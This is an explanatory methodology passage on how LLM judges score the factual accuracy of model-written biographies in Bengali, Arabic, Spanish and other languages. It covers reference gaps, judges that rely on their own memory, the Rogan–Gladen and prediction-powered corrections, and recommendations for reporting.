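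In 100 of these cases, GPT-4 accepted a claim that the article did not support but other sources confirmed. In another 23, it accepted a claim that neither the article nor other sources supported, and in nine it overlooked evidence in the passages. In its 180 disagreements, Gemini Pro accepted 35 claims that only other sources confirmed and six that neither the article nor other sources supported.

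Two Arabic examples show the benefit and the danger of widening the reference. One judge accepted the claim that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had a big moustache, which is true but missing from his Arabic article. A judge also accepted the claim that Lucy Stone helped found the National Woman Suffrage Association, but she helped found its rival, the American Woman Suffrage Association.

GPT-4 seems to have known many of the missing facts, not just guessed. In the sample from Gemini's Bengali biographies, GPT-4 accepted 19 unsupported claims and 18 of them were true, whereas the coverage estimate for those biographies implies that only about 60% of all unsupported claims were true. Against the internet labels, GPT-4 with one native article was about 86% accurate on Gemini's claims in each of the three languages. In Bengali, this made it nearly as accurate as Gemini with Google search.

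The article still mattered, even when it was thin. Vu and colleagues also ran the judges with no article at all. If $S$ is the share of claims a judge accepts, $A$ its accuracy and $T$ the share of claims that are true, the share of all claims that are false but accepted is

$$FP=\frac{1+S-A-T}{2}$$

For Gemini's Arabic biographies, $T$ is 0.704. When GPT-4 judged the claims with the article, $S$ was 0.684 and $A$ was 0.859, so it accepted about a fifth of the false claims. Without the article, $S$ rose to 0.873 and $A$ fell to 0.753, so it accepted about 70% of the false claims.

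A score can also be close to correct even when the judge accepts most of the false claims. When given no article, Gemini accepted 77.3% of the claims in its own Bengali biographies, close to the correct score of 82.0%. But it rejected about a fifth of the true claims and accepted more than 60% of the false ones, and these errors largely cancelled out. Mistral 7B, a smaller judge, was only 55% to 61% accurate from memory in the three languages, far less accurate than if it had accepted every claim.

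A second company's model is not necessarily an independent check. When GPT-4 and Gemini judged from their own knowledge, each accepted about nine in ten of the false claims in GPT-4's Arabic biographies. Models trained on similar text may accept the same mistakes.

Newer judges may rely less on memory. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that graded answers against a reference answer. The study replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and told the judges to grade by it, so an answer matching the wrong reference should have passed. On science questions with a random replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Most of the judges' errors were rejections of answers that matched the wrong reference. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

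The problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judge had learned in training. Lee and colleagues also found larger drops when the wrong answer was a famous name. A judge that had learned nothing about Mlangali would probably follow the text more closely than one grading an answer about Elizabeth II. However, the test used references that contradicted what the judge had learned, whereas a thin article usually contains nothing about the claim. If GPT-5 sticks to the reference just as closely in that case, it would reject true claims that GPT-4 accepted from memory, and scores in poorly covered languages could fall when an evaluator upgrades the judge.

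### Fact-checking with no evidence

Some researchers now use the model's memory on purpose. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods on nine sets of claims. The simplest asks a model whether a claim is true. Others use the probabilities the model assigns to the claim's words, on the assumption that these are lower for false statements. The paper's own method, INTRA, trains small classifiers on the activations in the model's middle layers and combines their outputs.

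The table gives AUROC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. AVeriTeC contains real English claims that people have fact-checked, and X-Fact contains such claims in 25 languages.

| Method | Average of nine sets | AVeriTeC (English) | X-Fact (25 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with five Google snippets | 77.7 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked without search | 74.7 | 62.9 | 51.9 |
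| INTRA, using Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1, asked without search | 84.0 | 76.7 | 62.8 |

On average, INTRA matched the version with search and ran about 17 times faster. But eight of the nine sets are in English, so the average doesn't show a large weakness. On X-Fact, Llama without search did barely better than guessing, and GPT-4.1 scored 14 points lower than on AVeriTeC. The version with search lost only about a point. The two sets contain different claims, so language may not explain the whole difference. As in the SEEK test, search may also have found the fact-checkers' own articles.

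After filtering, X-Fact had 1,131 claims, and only five languages had enough for separate results. The best method scored 71 in Romanian, 69 in Tamil, 67 in Indonesian, 64 in Georgian and 59 in Portuguese. The averages across the methods were between 55 and 63. INTRA was best in Georgian, and probability-based methods were best in the other four. Choosing the best method after seeing the results makes its scores somewhat too high, and an evaluator would not know in advance which method to use.

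Portuguese came last despite having far more online text than Georgian, so the amount of text available doesn't simply determine these results. Asking the models directly had another problem outside English, where up to 58% of inputs led to a refusal or something similar. Dropping those claims makes the scored sample unrepresentative, and counting them as unsupported repeats the original error.

### Strict judges and knowledgeable judges

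A strict judge's score has a clear meaning. If the judge accepts only what a particular article supports, anyone can check its labels against that article, and a second team can repeat the measurement. But the judge also rejects true claims that the article omits, and in Bengali these made up a large share of the true claims.

A knowledgeable judge gave much more accurate labels in the same test. But when GPT-4 accepts a claim without support, nobody can tell whether its verdict is based on a reliable book, a chatbot's mistake or no source. Its verdicts may also change when the developer replaces the model. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same trade-off in grading short answers, where judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers and judges that rely only on a reference are limited by its gaps. Averaging several judges doesn't remove an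 error they all share.

Web search with a strict judge seems the better compromise for well-documented subjects, because it adds evidence that a person can still inspect. The judge needs to identify the page it relied on, and the Spanish and Arabic results suggest that someone should check a sample of the accepted claims as well as the rejected ones. For someone as obscure as Mlangali, web search and the judge's own knowledge may both fail.

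## Correcting and reporting scores when coverage is uneven

A factuality pipeline may reject true claims because it can't find text that confirms them. An evaluator can estimate how many true claims it rejects and correct the score, but this requires human labels in every language. Sometimes those labels are more useful on their own than as a correction to the automatic score.

### Measuring the error rates

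The evaluator draws a random sample of claims from the answers under test and asks native speakers to check them with any source they like, including printed books and phone calls. The annotators should not see the pipeline's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the pipeline's sensitivity and specificity. For Gemini's Bengali biographies, the internet-based labels of Vu and colleagues divide every 1,000 claims like this:

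| | Pipeline: supported | Pipeline: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 432 | 388 |
| False claims | 6 | 174 |

Sensitivity is 432/820, or 0.527, and specificity is 174/180, or 0.967.

Vu and colleagues paid their six annotators $15 to $25 an hour, after a qualification task and an hour of training. Assuming each claim takes three minutes to check, 500 claims take 25 hours. At those rates, having two annotators check every claim costs $750 to $1,250 per language, or at least $22,500 for 30 languages.

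ul Islam and colleagues relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted for 25 of their 30 languages because human labels were too expensive. They defend this because, in the five languages with both kinds of labels, the resulting hallucination rates correlated at 0.83. But the choice still affects comparisons. With GPT-4's labels, Llama 3 8B had a hallucination rate of 11.8% in both Turkish and Russian. With human labels, the rates were 13.2% and 10.0%.

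Specificity is hard to measure for accurate models because their answers contain few false claims. A sample of 200 claims would include about 36 false ones from Gemini's Bengali biographies but only five from GPT-4's, which is far too few. Annotators also miss some true claims. If the only record of Zawadi Mlangali's teaching years is in a library in Dar es Salaam, they may mark a true claim about them false, and the measured sensitivity will be too high. It helps to let annotators answer "cannot tell" and to report how often they do.

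### Testing coverage with claims known to be true

An evaluator can also start from facts instead of answers. Suppose a Tanzanian researcher collects 200 facts from newspapers, school histories and printed reference works, and writes each one as a Swahili claim that a chatbot might make. The pipeline labels 84 of them supported, so its sensitivity on these claims is 42%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Somebody then searches the reference corpus by hand and finds support for 100 of the 200. Coverage is 50%, so better retrieval or judging could not raise sensitivity much beyond that.

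This test needs no response model, so an evaluator can run it before generating any answers and repeat it for every new judge. Finding the sources takes most of the effort. They should be independent of Wikipedia, since facts copied from the reference corpus would always be covered.

The main objection to this test is that the researcher's facts may differ from the ones a model writes. Facts from a school yearbook, for example, are probably more obscure than most of what a chatbot writes, so they would make coverage look too low. Choosing facts of the same types, and about the same people, as those in the model's answers reduces this problem. The test also doesn't measure specificity, the share of false claims that the scorer rejects. Researchers can create false claims for this by changing one detail in each true one, but these errors may be easier or harder to catch than a model's own.

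### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. It solves the formula for the expected score $S$ for the share of true claims, $\pi$:

$$\pi=\frac{S+sp-1}{se+sp-1}$$

For Gemini's Bengali biographies, the pipeline's score was 0.438, so

$$\pi=\frac{0.438+0.967-1}{0.527+0.967-1}=\frac{0.405}{0.494}\approx0.82$$

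The annotators also found 82% of these claims true. The formula has to return the annotators' figure because its error rates come from the same claims as the score, so the match is not evidence that the method works.

Error rates from another language give a very different result. With the Spanish rates for Gemini's biographies ($se=0.727$, $sp=0.825$), the same score of 0.438 becomes 0.263/0.552, or 0.48. An evaluator who measured the pipeline's errors only in Spanish would conclude that more than half of Gemini's Bengali claims were false.

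Using error rates from another model in the same language is a fairer test of the correction. The table corrects the scores of GPT-4's biographies with the error rates from Gemini's. All figures are percentages.

| GPT-4's biographies | Automatic score | Corrected with Gemini's rates | Annotators, whole internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.8 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Arabic | 73.7 | 98 | 90.5 |
| Bengali | 53.0 | 101 | 97.5 |

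The automatic scores were 17 to 45 points too low, while the corrected figures are 3 to 8 points too high. The formula can also return an impossible score above 100%, as it did for Bengali. Evaluators usually cap such scores at 100%.

Borrowing error rates between models can fail badly, however. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions from an exam benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with $se+sp-1$ at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

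Something similar could happen with factuality scores, because sensitivity depends on which facts a model includes. Fiedler recommends measuring $se+sp-1$ separately for each model before sharing any rates, but this requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

It is also risky to carry over a judge's precision, or how often its "unsupported" label is right. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formula for medical tests. In the terms used here, the share of unsupported labels that fall on false claims is

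$$\frac{sp\,(1-\pi)}{(1-se)\,\pi+sp\,(1-\pi)}$$

With the Bengali error rates, this is 31% when 82% of the claims are true and 5% when 97.5% are, even though those rates are the same in both cases.

### Why the correction can be very uncertain

The correction divides by $se+sp-1$, so it magnifies any error in the score. With the Bengali rates, one point of error in $S$ becomes two points in $\pi$. If $se+sp-1$ were 0.1, the same error would become ten points. At zero, the pipeline accepts true and false claims equally often, so its score contains no information about the true share, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge does better than chance.

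The error rates are themselves estimates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reviews several ways to put an interval around the corrected figure. Most treat sensitivity and specificity as known, and the original Rogan–Gladen interval, which doesn't, is known to perform poorly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a newer interval, which starts from this variance:

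$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\dfrac{S(1-S)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{sp(1-sp)}{m_0}+\pi^2\,\dfrac{se(1-se)}{m_1}}{(se+sp-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims with automatic labels only, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of true and false claims in the human-checked sample. Increasing $n$ is easy, but it shrinks only the term that contains $n$.

With the Bengali rates, 2,000 automatic labels and 200 human-checked claims, of which 164 are true, the corrected score has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. If the evaluator ignored the pipeline and reported the share of the 200 claims that people found true, the margin would be only 5 points. For a single model with a pipeline this weak, the correction therefore wastes human labels. It is worthwhile only if the evaluator can reuse the same 200 labels for many models.

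Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are right. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' responses, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

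Lee and colleagues applied the correction to the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The average bias fell to nearly zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

### Prediction-powered inference

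Prediction-powered inference uses the same two ingredients, a small human sample and many automatic labels, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the automatic score is off in the checked sample and subtracts that error from the score for all claims. If $S_{\text{all}}$ and $S_{\text{checked}}$ are the automatic scores for all claims and for the checked ones, and $H$ is the share of checked claims that people found true, then

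$$\hat\pi=H+\lambda\,(S_{\text{all}}-S_{\text{checked}})$$

The basic method sets $\lambda$ to 1. A refinement, PPI++, uses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, so an uninformative pipeline gets little weight.

Suppose the pipeline marks 45% of all claims as supported but only 42% of the ones people checked, and people found 81% of the checked claims true. The checked claims seem slightly worse than the full set, so the basic method raises the estimate from 81% to 84%. With $\lambda$ at 0.27, roughly the best value for the Bengali pipeline, PPI++ raises it to about 82%.

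*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Its formulas and the one above give the following margins for Gemini's Bengali biographies, again with 200 human labels and 2,000 automatic ones.

| Method | Margin with eight Wikipedia passages | Margin with Google search |
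|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.3 points | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±13.6 points | ±7.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.2 points | ±5.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.0 points | ±4.3 points |

With the Wikipedia pipeline, PPI++ narrows the margin of error as much as about 30 extra human labels would, which barely justifies the effort. With search, it does as much as about 100 extra labels, so a statistical correction works best after the evaluator has improved the reference. These margins assume that claims are independent, but claims about the same person are not, so the real margins are wider. An evaluator should calculate them by resampling whole biographies.

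Prediction-powered inference also fails when the human sample doesn't represent the answers under test. With the Bengali rates, the automatic score is 38 points too low for a model that is right 82% of the time but only 27 points too low for one that is right 60% of the time. Adding 38 points to the weaker model's score would give 71%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct 60% if the error rates stayed the same, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But if the new answers are about more obscure people, sensitivity changes too, and both methods give wrong results.

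Each model and language therefore needs its own human sample. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate samples put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside its interval. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports better results for ranking models on two sets of exam questions, GPQA and Omni-MATH. With human-verified labels for 5% of the items, the estimated rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.77 and 0.79, and about 89% of the intervals contained the true value.

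The choice of which claims to check also matters. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes that evaluators choose what to label independently of earlier results. Evaluators who start with a random sample and then focus on suspicious claims need one of the newer versions that allow for this. Lee, Fiedler and their colleagues tested the corrections on exams and chat preferences, so their results don't show how well the corrections work when the reference corpus is full of gaps.

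### Bounds from three labels

An evaluator without human labels can report a range instead of a corrected score. Suppose a judge with three labels checks 100 claims and marks 60 supported, 5 refuted and 35 not found. Counting the 35 as false gives a lower bound of 60% on the share of true claims, and counting them as true gives an upper bound of 95%. These bounds hold if the other 65 labels are right.

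Dropping the unfound claims gives 60 out of 65, or 92%, but this assumes that they are true as often as the rest. If 25 of the 35 are true, the correct figure is 85%, and if only five are, it is 65%. Dropping them also does not penalize made-up claims that no source mentions. If the model added 20 of these, the lower bound would fall to 50%, but the score without unfound claims would stay at 92%.

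The range is easy to compute but often too wide to be useful. If another language had a range of 80% to 90%, nobody could tell which language had the more accurate answers. The judge's mistakes also shift the range. A claim wrongly marked refuted lowers the upper bound, and if the evidence supported the claim, the lower bound falls too.

Checking a sample of the unfound claims narrows the range efficiently. Suppose the evaluator scores 1,000 claims with the same proportions, and people check 50 of the 350 unfound ones and find 70% of them true. The estimated share of true claims is then the 60% labeled supported plus 70% of the 35% unfound, or 84.5%, with a margin of about 4 points. Checking 50 claims drawn from the whole set would leave a margin of 10 points. The smaller margin depends on the supported and refuted labels being right, so people should check a few of those too, especially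 after a web search.

Published data rarely distinguish claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims it doesn't cover. Vu and colleagues' annotation rules, for example, required "not supported" whenever the Wikipedia page had nothing related to a claim, so that label includes both kinds.

### Matching subjects or reporting by coverage level

To compare languages more fairly, an evaluator can choose subjects with similar coverage in each language, such as people whose native articles contain about the same number of facts. ul Islam and colleagues did something similar when they required articles to have a minimum length and signs of repeated editing. Matching needs no human labels, but measuring coverage takes work. Like requiring an article in every language, matching also leaves out people such as Mlangali.

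The alternative is to keep all subjects and report a separate score for each level of coverage, such as no article, a short article and a long one. Suppose the pipeline gives 80% for people with long articles and 40% for people with short ones, in both languages. If 80% of the people in language A and 20% in language B have long articles, and the rest have short ones, the overall scores are 72% and 48%. The separate scores are the same in both languages, so the gap comes entirely from the mix of article lengths.

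Reporting scores by coverage level requires more answers, because each level must contain enough people. The levels must also mean the same thing in every language, which word counts alone don't ensure. For people with no article, a score from a single-article reference is worthless, so they need human checking or a different reference. Reporting by level still seems better than matching when the budget allows it, since readers can pick out the well-covered subjects themselves but can't recover those that matching removed.

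### What a comparison between languages should report

Current practice leaves out much of this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and found 650 papers that mention language models as judges. Only 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings, and only one of those combined verdicts from several judges. The survey also found that researchers generally tended to trust the judges too much.

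For factuality scores, a report should contain at least five things.

| What to state | Cost | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The reference corpus, its language and its date, with saved search results | Little beyond storage | Copyright may prevent the evaluator from publishing the saved pages |
| The share of claims not found, separate from the share refuted | A judge with three labels | Judges confuse the two labels |
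| The number of claims per answer | None, since the software already counts them | Extraction errors differ between languages, so the counts aren't fully comparable |
| How the evaluator chose the subjects, and how many have no article | A few hours of looking up pages | Developers could train models on a published list |
| Sensitivity and specificity from human checks, with margins | Perhaps $1,000 per language | The rates go out of date when the response model, judge or reference changes |

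The number of claims is the easiest item to add, and it can change how readers interpret a score. GPT-4's biographies in Vu and colleagues' larger set averaged 81 claims in Spanish and 46 in Bengali. Even if every claim were true in both languages, readers of the Bengali biographies would get only a little over half as much information as readers of the Spanish ones.

Without human-checked error rates, it is safer not to rank languages. Vu and colleagues reached this conclusion after they had two open models, Mistral 7B and BLOOMZ, judge English claims and a reference text that had both been translated into eight other languages. Within each language, the judges ranked the response models in much the same order as the original scores did. But the scores for the same claims varied considerably between languages.
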